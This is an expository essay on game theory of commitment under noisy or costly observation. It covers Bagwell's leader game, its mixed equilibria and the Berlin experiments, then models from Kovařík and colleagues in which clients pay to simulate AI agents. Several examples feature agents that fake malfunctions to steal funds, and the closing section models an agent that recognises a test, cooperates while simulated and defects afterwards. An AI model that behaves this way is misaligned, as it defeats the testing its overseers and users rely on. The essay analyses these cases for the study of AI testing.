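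To compare the overall accuracy of 55% with Friedman and Singh's model, we can convert it to a misperception rate. An observer who misreads each person with probability a, and guesses when two people look alike to him, will pick the right one of a pair with probability 1 − a, so 55% accuracy corresponds to a misperception rate of about 45%. In the model's state with vengeance and trust, the rate never exceeds about 21%. A stranger's face alone is therefore much too unreliable a check to sustain that state. People usually know more about each other than a photograph shows, and reputation or gossip would have to supply the remaining information.

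Faked anger can also backfire. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) reports two experiments, one with face-to-face negotiation and one over video. Compared with showing no emotion, faking anger led the other side to demand more, because it reduced trust. Showing anger that was really felt led the other side to demand less, because the negotiator seemed tough.

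Reed and DeScioli's actress did better with her angry face, probably because she was trained and on screen only briefly, whereas a negotiator has to keep up the act while the other side watches. If so, whether a fake goes undetected depends heavily on how long the inspection lasts.

Faking also seems to hurt the faker even when nobody challenges it. WashU's *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating* describes research by Rachel Campagna, Alexandra Mislin and Bill Bottom, who paid some negotiators a bonus to express anger. Those negotiators were later willing to compensate the people they had been angry with, and paid more than negotiators who had never shown anger.

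## A leader whose move is seen through noise

In the trust game, partners had to judge a stranger's temper from her looks. Economists have also studied a simpler problem, in which the observer knows exactly what the other player wants and only has to see one action she has already taken. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a little noise in the observer's view of that action removes the whole benefit of moving first, although one would expect it to weaken the commitment only slightly.

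### A firm that moves first

In Bagwell's example, two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a large or a normal output, and the follower chooses a small or a normal one. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

| | Follower: small output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does (6 instead of 5, or 4 instead of 3). The follower can work this out, so it chooses normal output too, and each firm gets 4.

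Now suppose the leader moves first and the follower sees her choice. His best reply to large output is small output, which earns him 2 instead of 1, and his best reply to normal output is normal output. The leader therefore chooses large output, which earns her 5, over normal output, which earns her 4. Her large output works as a commitment because she can't reverse it. Once the follower has chosen small output, she would prefer to cut back to normal output and earn 6.

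Next, suppose that the follower sees only a signal, which reads "large" or "normal" and is wrong with a small probability ε. Always choosing large output is then no longer an equilibrium strategy for the leader. In equilibrium the follower would know her strategy, so if the signal read "normal", he would conclude that it was wrong. He would therefore choose small output whatever the signal read. But then her choice would have no influence on his, and she could do better by switching to normal output, which would earn her 6.

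If she always chooses normal output, he again ignores the signal and chooses normal output too. Switching to large output would give her 3 instead of 4, so she does not switch. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and she earns 4 in it, the same as if she had not moved first.

This argument does not depend on the size of ε, so an error rate of one in a million has the same effect as one in ten. The leader fails because the follower is so sure she has kept her commitment that he dismisses any evidence to the contrary, which gives her a reason to break it.

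### Cheating as often as the signal errs

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) responded to Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showing that his conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. Under fairly general conditions, there is a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches that of full commitment as the noise disappears.

Suppose a signal is wrong 10% of the time and the leader chooses large output in 90 games out of 100. The signal wrongly reads "normal" in 9 of those 90 games, and correctly reads "normal" in 9 of the 10 games where she chooses normal output, so a "normal" signal is right exactly half the time. The follower loses 1 whether he mistakes large output for normal or normal for large, so he is indifferent between the two responses to a "normal" signal. A "large" signal is right 81 times out of 82, and he always responds to it with small output.

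The leader has to be indifferent too. Let r be the probability that the follower gives her the benefit of the doubt, choosing small output although the signal reads "normal". Her average payoffs are

large output: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (5r + 3(1 − r)) = 4.8 + 0.2r

normal output: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (6r + 4(1 − r)) = 4.2 + 1.8r.

These are equal when r = 0.375. The follower therefore ignores an unfavourable signal 37.5% of the time, and the leader earns 4.875, compared with 5 under perfect observation. At noise level ε, the leader breaks her commitment with probability ε, the follower ignores an unfavourable signal with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), and the leader earns 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

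The rate of cheating equals the rate of noise only because the follower loses the same amount from either of his two possible mistakes. If he lost twice as much by punishing a kept commitment as by trusting a broken one, the leader could cheat about 18% of the time at the same level of noise.

In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely commits. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated all three by computer and found that the high-commitment equilibrium exists only when the signal is right at least 75% of the time. At 10% noise, the three equilibria compare as follows.

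| Equilibrium | Leader commits | Small output after "large" | Small output after "normal" | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Low commitment | 10% | 62.5% | 0% | 4.125 | 3.7 |
| High commitment | 90% | 100% | 37.5% | 4.875 | 2.1 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the follower would earn the same 2.1 by ignoring the signal and always choosing small output. He would prefer to be unable to see the signal at all, provided the leader knew it, because then both would earn 4. With noise, each player earns at least as much as in the worse of the two other cases, perfect observation and no observation.

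Better inspection reduces cheating here, although it increased bluffing in the constructed example. The results differ because Bagwell's follower is undecided about a leader who fails the check, while the challenger in that example was undecided about defenders who passed it. As the signal improves, a failure becomes stronger evidence that the leader cheated, so she has to cheat less to keep the follower undecided.

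### False alarms and missed cheats

Bagwell's signal makes two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, when it reads "normal" although the leader chose large output, and it can miss a cheat. Almost all the damage comes from false alarms. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the rate of missed cheats, the follower is undecided after a "normal" signal when

(games with normal output) / (games with large output) = α / (1 − β).

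With no false alarms, no cheating is required, because a "normal" signal proves that the leader cheated and the follower can safely act on it. If she cheats, she earns 4 + 2β on average, which is no more than 5 as long as β is at most one half. So a check that misses half of all cheats but never raises a false alarm can support full commitment without randomising, while a check that is right 99.9% of the time in both directions cannot.

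*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example that supports the same conclusion. The follower sees the leader's choice perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which has happened. With the paper's payoffs, the leader commits for certain in equilibrium if p is at least three quarters. With Bagwell's payoffs, one half would be enough. Seeing nothing harms commitment less than seeing the wrong move, because it gives the follower no contrary evidence to dismiss as an error.

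Oechssler and Schlag (1997) note in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* that a leader's mistakes can also preserve the value of her commitment. Suppose she always means to choose large output but slips 15% of the time, while the signal is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 games, 85 produce a false "normal" signal and 135 a true one. The follower then does better to believe a "normal" signal, which gives the leader a good reason to try to commit every time. In the mixed equilibrium, deliberate cheating makes the signal worth believing in the same way. The follower has reason to act on an unfavourable signal only if the leader breaks her commitment, by accident or on purpose, at least about as often as the signal errs.

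Commitment may also recover its value when the leader knows something about herself that the follower doesn't, such as what she wants. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines this case. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives when the noise is small, however many players there are.

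### When looking has a price

A follower might instead be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only if he pays. If he is already certain what she will choose, he has no reason to pay even a cent to look. Her choice then can't influence him, so she has no reason to commit.

When there are only a few possible actions, randomising solves this problem too. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's game can pay 0.05 to see the leader's move. If the leader cheats 5% of the time, looking saves him 1 in every twenty games on average, or 0.05 per game, which equals the fee. If he looks half the time, cheating brings her 4 or 6 with equal probability. That averages 5, the same as committing, so she keeps the full value of her commitment.

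Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, found that this solution fails in contests, where rivals can spend any amount to improve their chances of a prize. As an example, take two lobbies competing for a ruling worth $150 to A and $100 to B, and let each lobby's chance of winning equal its share of the total spending. (The figures here are calculated from a simple case of their model.)

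| | A spends | B spends | A wins | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | $36 | $24 | 60% | $54 | $16 |
| A goes first, B looks for free | $56.25 | $18.75 | 75% | $56.25 | $6.25 |
| A goes first, B must pay to look | $36 | $24 | 60% | $54 | $16 |

If B expected A to spend $56.25, it would spend $18.75 without paying to check. But if B will spend $18.75 whatever A does, A does best by spending only about $34. B can foresee this, so it won't expect A to spend $56.25. The only amounts that neither lobby would want to change, given what the other spends, are those they would choose if they moved at the same time.

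A would like to be unpredictable so that B would have a reason to look. But however often she expects B to look, one level of spending earns her more than any other, so she chooses it, and B knows what it is without looking. This result holds for any fee above zero. In this example the fee benefits B, who never pays it and earns $9.75 more than if looking were free.

Morgan and Várdy contrast this with what they call a tournament, where the second player can pay to see the result of the first player's effort instead of the effort itself. A long jumper may know exactly how hard her rival will try and still want to know how far the rival jumped, because the result also depends on luck. If the fee is small enough, the second player pays to see the result, and the first player keeps her advantage.

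*The Fragility of Commitment*, a later paper, extends the negative result to many standard games of competition between firms and finds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer go further and doubt that the negative results apply to real situations. They argue that nobody is completely certain of another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so looking is always worth something. That seems right, but looking may be worth little when the doubt is small. In Bagwell's game, a follower who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the leader has cheated would give up at most 0.001 of his payoff to find out.

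In Morgan and Várdy's contest, the follower either pays for a perfect view of the leader's move or sees nothing. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, by Pelosse, lets him choose how precisely to look, though more precision costs more and he can never be certain. If the leader is the likelier winner, in one equilibrium she randomises and earns even more than under free and perfect observation. But two of Pelosse's assumptions make it easier for her to be unpredictable. She can have a trustworthy third party randomise for her, and when the follower's signal fails to show her actual effort, it shows another draw from the same random process. A leader without such help would still face the temptation that defeated her in Morgan and Várdy's version.

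### What players did in Berlin

Neither Bagwell's argument nor van Damme and Hurkens's reply establishes which equilibrium people would reach. Oechssler and Schlag studied this question theoretically, using several models of populations that learn or evolve. Most of the models allow the no-commitment equilibrium to prevail, and some select it outright. In one, where players copy or adopt more successful strategies and occasionally experiment at random, it prevails in the long run whenever the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level (more than 10 players at 10% noise). The high-commitment outcome always prevails in only one model, and Oechssler and Schlag consider that model's assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

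Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, studied this question with 142 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin. Half played leaders and half followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The payoffs differed from Bagwell's, but the equilibrium probabilities were the same. A leader earned 4.80 Deutschmarks if her commitment succeeded and 3.20 if both players chose normal output.

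To create the noise, each leader stuck a label with her choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters reported her choice correctly or incorrectly on the outside. The follower read the outside, wrote down his own choice and then opened the envelope.

| Signal accuracy | Participants | Rounds | Leaders committing, first round | Last round | All rounds |
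|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 5 | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| 99% | 40 | 5 | 65% | 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 40 | 5 | 35% | 70% | 51% |
| 90% | 22 | 10 | 27% | 82% | 71% |

At first, 10% noise discouraged commitment, much as Bagwell's argument predicts. But leaders soon learned to commit. In each of the last three rounds of the longest session, 9 of the 11 leaders committed. The other two were the same people each time, and they explained that they found normal output less risky. Commitment was more common with 1% noise than with none. Huck and Müller suspect that players with perfect signals got bored and started varying their choices.

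The followers contradicted the pure prediction even more clearly. Under that prediction, they ignore the signal and always choose normal output, but after a "large" signal they chose it only 7.5% of the time. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, published in a journal in 2000, used four versions of the game and again found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

Huck and Müller suggest that players may have learned the mixed equilibrium, and the leaders' choices in the final rounds are compatible with that. The followers' choices fit it less well. At 10% noise, followers should have chosen small output after 37.5% of "normal" signals. Adding up the counts for every round shows that they did so in 10 of 84 cases, or 12%. Huck and Müller's own tests covered only final rounds. They rejected the prediction that followers always choose small output after a "large" signal,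 but not a version that allows for occasional slips. They could not reject the predicted response to a "normal" signal, but those rounds contained only five such signals.

A simpler account is that followers believed the signal, whether or not it showed a commitment, and leaders learned that they earned more by committing. With 10% noise and a follower who always believes the signal, a leader earns 4.48 Deutschmarks on average by committing and 3.52 by producing the normal output. Followers were not naive to believe the signal. In every session with noise, the share of leaders who did not commit was larger than the signal's error rate, so a signal that the leader had not committed was more likely to be true than false. The few cautious or experimenting leaders had the same effect as the slips described above.

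So of the two predictions, the mixed one better matches how often experienced leaders commit, but its explanation is probably wrong. The sessions were short, and Oechssler and Schlag's results concern a much longer run. The signal was also free, so the sessions don't show what people do when they must pay to look. *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) tested that case in the laboratory.

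### Reading the game as a threat in code

Bagwell's payoffs, unchanged, fit a game in which the leader threatens to retaliate. The leader is a defender who either installs a program that retaliates against attackers or leaves it out, and the follower is a challenger who either holds back or attacks.

| | Challenger holds back | Challenger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Program installed | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
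| Program left out | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The program burdens the defender whether or not the challenger attacks, so she installs it only to deter him. He wants to attack if she has left it out and hold back if she has installed it. If he inspects her system with a scanner that is wrong 10% of the time, the earlier results apply directly. In the high-commitment equilibrium, 10% of defenders leave the program out, and the challenger spares 37.5% of the defenders who fail the scan.

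False alarms matter more to the designer of such a scanner than the overall error rate suggests. An exact-copy check like Tennenholtz's never rejects a true copy, so a failed check always means the program is not a copy. A tool that tries to judge what unfamiliar code will do can wrongly reject a real commitment, and a challenger who is already convinced that everyone is committed will attribute every failure to scanner error. Taking the majority verdict of three independent scans would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and cheating in the high-commitment equilibrium would also fall to 2.8%, but both reductions would be smaller if the scans tended to make the same mistakes.

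However, this game omits much of the original problem. The challenger learns about only one move, the installation, and the payoffs assume that an installed program will retaliate. Unlike large output, which affects a competitor as soon as it reaches the market, a retaliation program affects an attacker only if it runs after the attack and does what its code appears to do. A scan that correctly reports "installed" doesn't establish either condition.

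Defenders in this game also don't differ in disposition. They all have the same payoffs, and those who cheat do so by choice, whereas the trust game included people who were vengeful and others who only looked it. If the share of defenders who would never install the program were larger than the scanner's error rate, a failed scan would be believable without any deliberate cheating.

A program may also bind its owner only to a range of actions, for example by ruling out surrender without fixing how hard it hits back. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study this kind of partial commitment, where the rules of the game specify which sets of actions a leader can commit to.

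Neither player in Bagwell's game can influence the error rate. But a defender who knows how the scanner works can write a harmless program that passes it, so the chance that the scanner misses a fake depends on how much effort she puts into the disguise.

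## An AI agent that can be simulated for a fee

Simulation can reveal what a program will do, unlike a scan that only detects that the program is installed. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models a game in which one player can pay to simulate the other. The simulation is never wrong, so a faked commitment goes undetected only when the first player decides not to pay the fee.

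### Alice and Bobble

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI agent to manage the money. If the agent cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split equally. But Bobble can instruct it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble does better by stealing from any client who trusts it, so Alice declines the offer and neither gains anything.

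Bobble then shares some of the agent's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run it in a sealed test environment and learn whether the agent will cooperate or defect. If she does, she trusts the agent only if it will cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are as follows.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
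| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate and she would be wasting the fee, but if she always trusted without simulating, Bobble would always defect. An equilibrium with trust therefore requires both to randomise.

Let d be the probability that the agent defects. On average, Alice earns

blind trust: 25(1 − d) − 100d

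simulation: 25(1 − d) − 7.

These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Cooperating and defecting earn Bobble the same on average when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she simulates with probability 5/6. Alice earns 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 on average, or $16,250, and Bobble earns $25,000.

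If 600 clients were in Alice's position, 500 would simulate Bobble and 100 would trust it blindly. Bobble would try to rob 42 of them. The simulations would expose 35 attempts, and the other seven clients would lose their savings. Faking fails five times in six, but when it succeeds, Bobble gains six times as much as it would by cooperating.

Simulation makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. In another kind of equilibrium, Bobble defects at least 72% of the time and Alice walks away without simulating. Bobble cooperates too rarely for a simulation to be worth the fee, and since Alice never simulates, Bobble gains nothing by defecting less.

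### What a lower fee changes

In the equilibrium with trust, Alice does not simulate more often when the fee falls. The following figures are calculated from the same payoffs.

| Fee | Agent defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83.3% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83.3% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83.3% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
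| $20,000 | 20% | 83.3% | $0 | $25,000 |

Alice must simulate Bobble at a rate that leaves it indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Because Bobble doesn't pay the fee, that rate is five sixths at any fee up to $20,000. If Bobble could steal twice as much, Alice would have to simulate it 11 times out of 12. The fee affects only how often Bobble must defect to make simulation worth buying. Above $20,000, Bobble would have to defect so often that Alice would rather walk away.

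Kovařík and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every two-player game with finitely many actions. As the fee changes, the simulator's equilibrium strategy can stay fixed while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly. This pattern breaks only at a finite number of fees.

### When the ability to simulate does harm

Alice and Bobble both benefit because only a lack of trust prevents a deal. More precisely, if Bobble could openly commit to one action, both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and his co-authors proved that in all such games, leaving aside certain ties in the payoffs, allowing simulation for a low enough fee creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

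In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. For example, if Alice wins money by guessing a number Bob has chosen, Bob wants simulation to be as expensive as possible.

More surprisingly, being able to simulate can leave a player worse off, even if simulation is free and voluntary. This happens in what Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game. The row player is the simulator, and her payoff is listed first.

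| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with left whatever the row player does, so she plays down. She earns 2 and he earns 1. But if he expects her to simulate him, he prefers right, because she will respond with up and he will earn 2. (His payoffs are those of Bagwell's leader with 3 subtracted from each, so her simulation gives him the first move.) At a fee of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which he plays right 95% of the time, while she simulates half the time and otherwise plays up. She then earns only 0.95. The original equilibrium also survives, so being able to simulate him can harm her but doesn't always.

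Simulation can also harm both players. In another of their examples, Alice proposes a joint business to Bob that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. Without simulation, she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If she can simulate Bob for a small fee, she can read the password and end up with 200, leaving him with −10, so he has good reason to refuse the proposal.

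He can't refuse every time in equilibrium, though, because Alice would then have no reason to pay for a simulation, and he could safely accept. With a fee of 1, the payoffs imply that he accepts 1 time in 100 and she simulates 10 times out of 11. She earns 1 on average and he earns nothing, compared with 100 each if simulation were impossible. Alice does better in this game when the fee is higher, even though she pays it.

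In some games, both players prefer an intermediate fee. Kovařík and colleagues construct one by letting Bob choose between this joint business and a guessing game in which Alice almost always loses 150 to him unless she simulates him. Either player can also decline to play. If simulation is impossible, Alice declines because Bob would choose the guessing game. If simulation is free, Bob declines because Alice would win the guessing game or steal the business profits.

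If the fee is 101, the extra 100 Alice would gain by stealing the password doesn't justify paying it, but protecting herself against the guessing game can. With the example's payoffs, Bob chooses the guessing game about once in 200 times and Alice simulates about a quarter of the time. She earns nearly 99 on average and he earns about 75. Both would earn nothing if simulation were free or unavailable. Bob would earn more if losing the guessing game hurt him more. If he stood to lose 450 instead of 150, Alice would need to simulate only 10% of the time, and he would earn about 90.

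It is computationally hard, in general, to work out whether simulation would improve a game for both sides. It is easier when the fee is low and the payoffs contain no coincidences, because the time needed to find all the equilibria then grows only in proportion to the number of possible outcomes.

### Knowing only the probabilities

So far, Alice has learned exactly what the agent will do. But an agent could base its choice on a physical source of randomness that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals only the probability of each action. If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, learning this doesn't help its opponent.

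In their example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. If the simulation revealed the robot's actual choice, then by the earlier reasoning the robot would defect 2% of the time and Alice would simulate it 80% of the time. On average, she would earn $17,600 and Bob would earn $20,000.

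But suppose she learns only that the robot cooperates with probability r. In thousands of dollars, trusting it is then worth

20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100.

If the robot always cooperates, Bob earns $20,000. He can earn more by lowering its reliability to 99%, because Alice is unlikely to walk away over a 1% risk when trusting the robot is still worth $18,800 to her. The same reasoning lets him go to 98%, and then lower. At 102/120, or 85%, trusting the robot is worth $2,000 to her, which only just covers her fee. Bob can go lower still, because once she has paid the fee she can't recover it by walking away. He stops at 100/120, or 83.3%, where trusting the robot is worth nothing to her, because she would refuse if it were any less reliable. At 83.3%, Bob earns an average of about $33,300 each time she trusts the robot.

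Alice can foresee that a simulation will reveal either a robot she should refuse or one that leaves her no better off than refusing. Either way, she would lose the $2,000 fee, so she never simulates. Without simulation, Bob's best robot always defects, and Alice walks away.

If simulation reveals the robot's exact action, Bob can't hide a small lapse in reliability, because the robot either cooperates on this occasion or doesn't. But if simulation reveals only the probability that the robot will cooperate, Bob can have it steal often enough to use up Alice's whole gain from trust without making her refuse. He has a strong reason to do this, because he gains $80,000 more when the robot steals than when it cooperates.

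The weaker simulation has an advantage in the password game, however. If the agent chooses the password at random, Alice learns only that every password is equally likely, which doesn't help her steal the money. The follow-up paper uses this to construct games in which both players benefit if the simulation reveals the agent's probabilities, but not if it reveals the agent's exact actions.

### Lending on safer terms

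Cooperation can return if Alice has an option between full trust and refusal. Suppose she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob then gain only $10,000 each, but if it defects, she loses $25,000 and Bob gains the same amount. In thousands, the two ways of trusting it are worth

full trust: 120r − 100

partial trust: 35r − 25.

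They are equal when 85r = 75, so r is 75/85, or 88.2%. (Kovařík and colleagues give this as 88.3% and the earlier figure of 83.3% as 83.5%.) Below 88.2%, Alice trusts the robot only partially. When she switches to partial trust, Bob's average gain drops from $29,400 to $11,800. He therefore stops at 88.2%, where Alice expects to gain about $5,900 before the fee, so she now has money to put toward it.

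Alice also needs a reason to pay for a simulation. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and his co-authors describe, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. Simulating saves her $25,000 whenever Bob has submitted the defecting robot, so at a fee of $2,000 he submits it 8% of the time, which makes her expected saving equal to the fee. She has to simulate 9 times out of 29, or 31%, to keep Bob indifferent between the two robots.

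| What simulation reveals | Alice's ways of trusting | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's action | Full | 80% | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Its probabilities | Full | Never | $0 | $0 |
| Its probabilities | Full or partial | 31% | $3,400 | $17,200 |

The payoffs in the table are calculated from those in the example. Partial trust restores cooperation, but Alice loses most of her gain. Counting both kinds of robot, Bob's side cooperates only 81% of the time.

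A safer option helps Alice only if it reduces her possible loss by a larger proportion than her possible gain. With full trust she can gain 20 or lose 100, while partial trust halves the gain to 10 and cuts the loss by three quarters to 25. An option with a gain of 10 and a loss of 50 would add nothing, because Alice could get the same average payoffs by tossing a coin to choose between full trust and walking away.

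The robot must also be unable to tell how far she trusts it, which is why she registers the business secretly. If it could see her choice before acting, Bob could make it behave badly towards every choice except the one he wanted, then lower its reliability for that choice until she gained nothing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning probabilities creates no equilibrium better for both sides in such games, provided that the simulated player never responds in a way worse for both than some alternative.

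Learning probabilities can also help when two people must agree on a venture as well as trust each other. If they prefer different ventures, Bob can submit a robot that chooses Alice's favourite most of the time and occasionally submit one that chooses his own. This gives Alice a reason to find out which robot he has submitted.

### If the simulated agent makes threats

Bobble wants Alice to see that its agent will cooperate. An agent that makes threats wants its target to see that it will retaliate, but the target would be better off if the threat were not credible. A slightly changed version of the constructed example from the first section shows the difference. A challenger can attack a defender or hold back, and any defender can now install a real retaliation program. Installing it lowers her payoff by 1, and carrying out the retaliation lowers it by a further 3. The challenger's payoff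 is listed first.

| | Program left out | Program installed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |
| Challenger attacks | 4, 0 | −6, −4 |

If the challenger can't see whether the defender has included the program, she does better by leaving it out, whatever he does. So he attacks and earns 4, and she earns nothing.

If the challenger can simulate the defender for a fee of 0.3 before deciding, there is an additional equilibrium in which defenders leave the program out 7.5% of the time, relying on him not to simulate. He simulates 10% of the time and otherwise holds back. Simulating earns him 0.075 × 4 − 0.3 = 0, the same as holding back. A defender earns 9 with the program and 10 × 0.9 = 9 without it. As in Alice's case, a lower fee reduces bluffing without changing how often the challenger simulates. But Alice gained $16,250 from being able to simulate, whereas the challenger's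 payoff falls from 4 to 0. The old equilibrium, in which he attacks, still exists, so this loss too is possible but not certain.

Learning only probabilities would not protect him. A program that retaliates half the time would deter him as well as one that always does, since he would lose 1 on average by attacking it. The defender has no reason to make it retaliate less often than that, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In these examples, trust fails under the weaker kind of simulation, but threats still work.

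These results depend heavily on what the simulator does after looking. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she always chooses her best response to what she finds. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply, since it rules out her making threats she would not want to carry out. A challenger who was sure to attack even when he found the program would make it useless, because installing it would give the defender −4 instead of 0. But he would lose 6 with each such attack, so the defender would believe him only if he had a commitment or a vindictive disposition of his own.

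Alice has the same difficulty with Bob's less reliable robots. If she could bind herself to refuse any robot below 95% reliability, trusting one that met her standard would be worth $14,000, which could easily cover the simulation fee. But once she has paid the fee and found that a robot is 84% reliable, trusting it is worth $800 and refusing it is worth nothing. The follow-up paper also assumes that she trusts the robot when she is indifferent between trusting and refusing it, but this matters less because Bob could make her prefer to trust it by raising its reliability very slightly.

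Kovařík and colleagues also comment on chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a crash is worth −10 to each driver, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 while the other gets 1, and both get 0 if both swerve. The game then has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, and in the third, each goes straight 10% of the time. If someone pays one driver to simulate the other, the only remaining outcome is that the simulated driver goes straight and the simulator sees this and swerves.

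This is bad for the simulator if the other driver would otherwise have swerved, and makes no difference if the simulator would have swerved anyway. Kovařík and colleagues add that it can even be good for the simulator, because they take the random equilibrium to be worse for both players than either of the other equilibria. That is true of a couple who want to meet but prefer different places, but not of these two drivers, who each average −0.1 in the random equilibrium, so the simulator would rather have that than always swerve.

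Such a subsidy may be hard to arrange. The follow-up paper points out that a person paid to simulate would be tempted to do it carelessly and keep some of the money. With an ordinary positive fee, there are still two equilibria in which one driver always swerves, because a driver who is already sure what the other will do has no reason to pay for a simulation.

### Spies who buy noisy reports

Economists studied paid inspection of an opponent's plans before anyone applied it to AI agents. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) examines games in which one player can buy noisy information about how the other has decided to respond. That information may be false, whereas Alice can only choose between a perfect simulation and none.

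For games with two players and two actions each, they found that the cost of information determines whether the spy buys it, but not what information she buys. The threat example suggests why. Suppose the challenger always buys a report that is right with probability a, and always acts on it. A defender with the program then earns 9a − 4(1 − a), and one without it earns 10(1 − a). These are equal when a is 14/23, or about 61%. Every defender would install the program if the reports were more accurate than that, and none would if they were less accurate. In either case the challenger would know what to expect and would stop buying. The defender's payoffs therefore determine how accurate the reports must be, just as Bobble's payoffs determine how often Alice simulates.

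Solan and Yariv also found that the spy treats her information as if it were certain, although she knows it may be wrong. This is rational because if she were undecided after one of the two possible reports, she could do equally well by choosing the same action after both, and she would have no reason to pay for them. In Bagwell's game, the follower could sometimes ignore an unfavourable signal because the signal was free.

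Their third finding concerns the chain-store game, a standard model of threats in business. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and if it does, the established firm fights it with a costly price war or accommodates it. Once a rival has entered, fighting earns the established firm less than accommodating, so without espionage the rival enters and the established firm accommodates. Solan and Yariv found that players use espionage in games of this type exactly when the established firm would earn a different amount if it could commit first. *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998), an earlier version of the work, describes the result when spying is cheap enough. Some established firms fight and others accommodate, so firms with a real commitment coexist with firms without one, as in the threat example.

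Spying therefore tells the spy something about her rival's plan, but a rival who knows about the spying can use the plan to influence her. Tauman and Barrachina, in *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence*, found that the second effect can outweigh the first. In their model, a firm considering entry spies on a monopolist. If both know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits when it is perfect, and the spy prefers it to be less accurate. If only the spy knows, the result is reversed. A potential target of threats may therefore want good intelligence, as long as nobody else knows how good it is.

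### When the agent recognises the test

Alice's simulation, like any inspection of code, is useful only if the code she runs is the code that will later manage her money. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the other party might refuse to share its code, to protect its privacy or trade secrets. Their model assumes that the simulation covers every part of the agent and that the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. They expect the second condition to become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable and situations more complicated. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testers must allow for the possibility that a system reasons strategically about being tested.

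A small extension of the Bobble example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a dishonest agent recognises a simulation with probability z. When it does, it cooperates during the test and steals the money afterwards. If Alice simulates with probability s, such an agent gets her money with probability (1 − s) + sz. Bobble is undecided between honesty and theft when

150 × (1 − s + sz) = 25.

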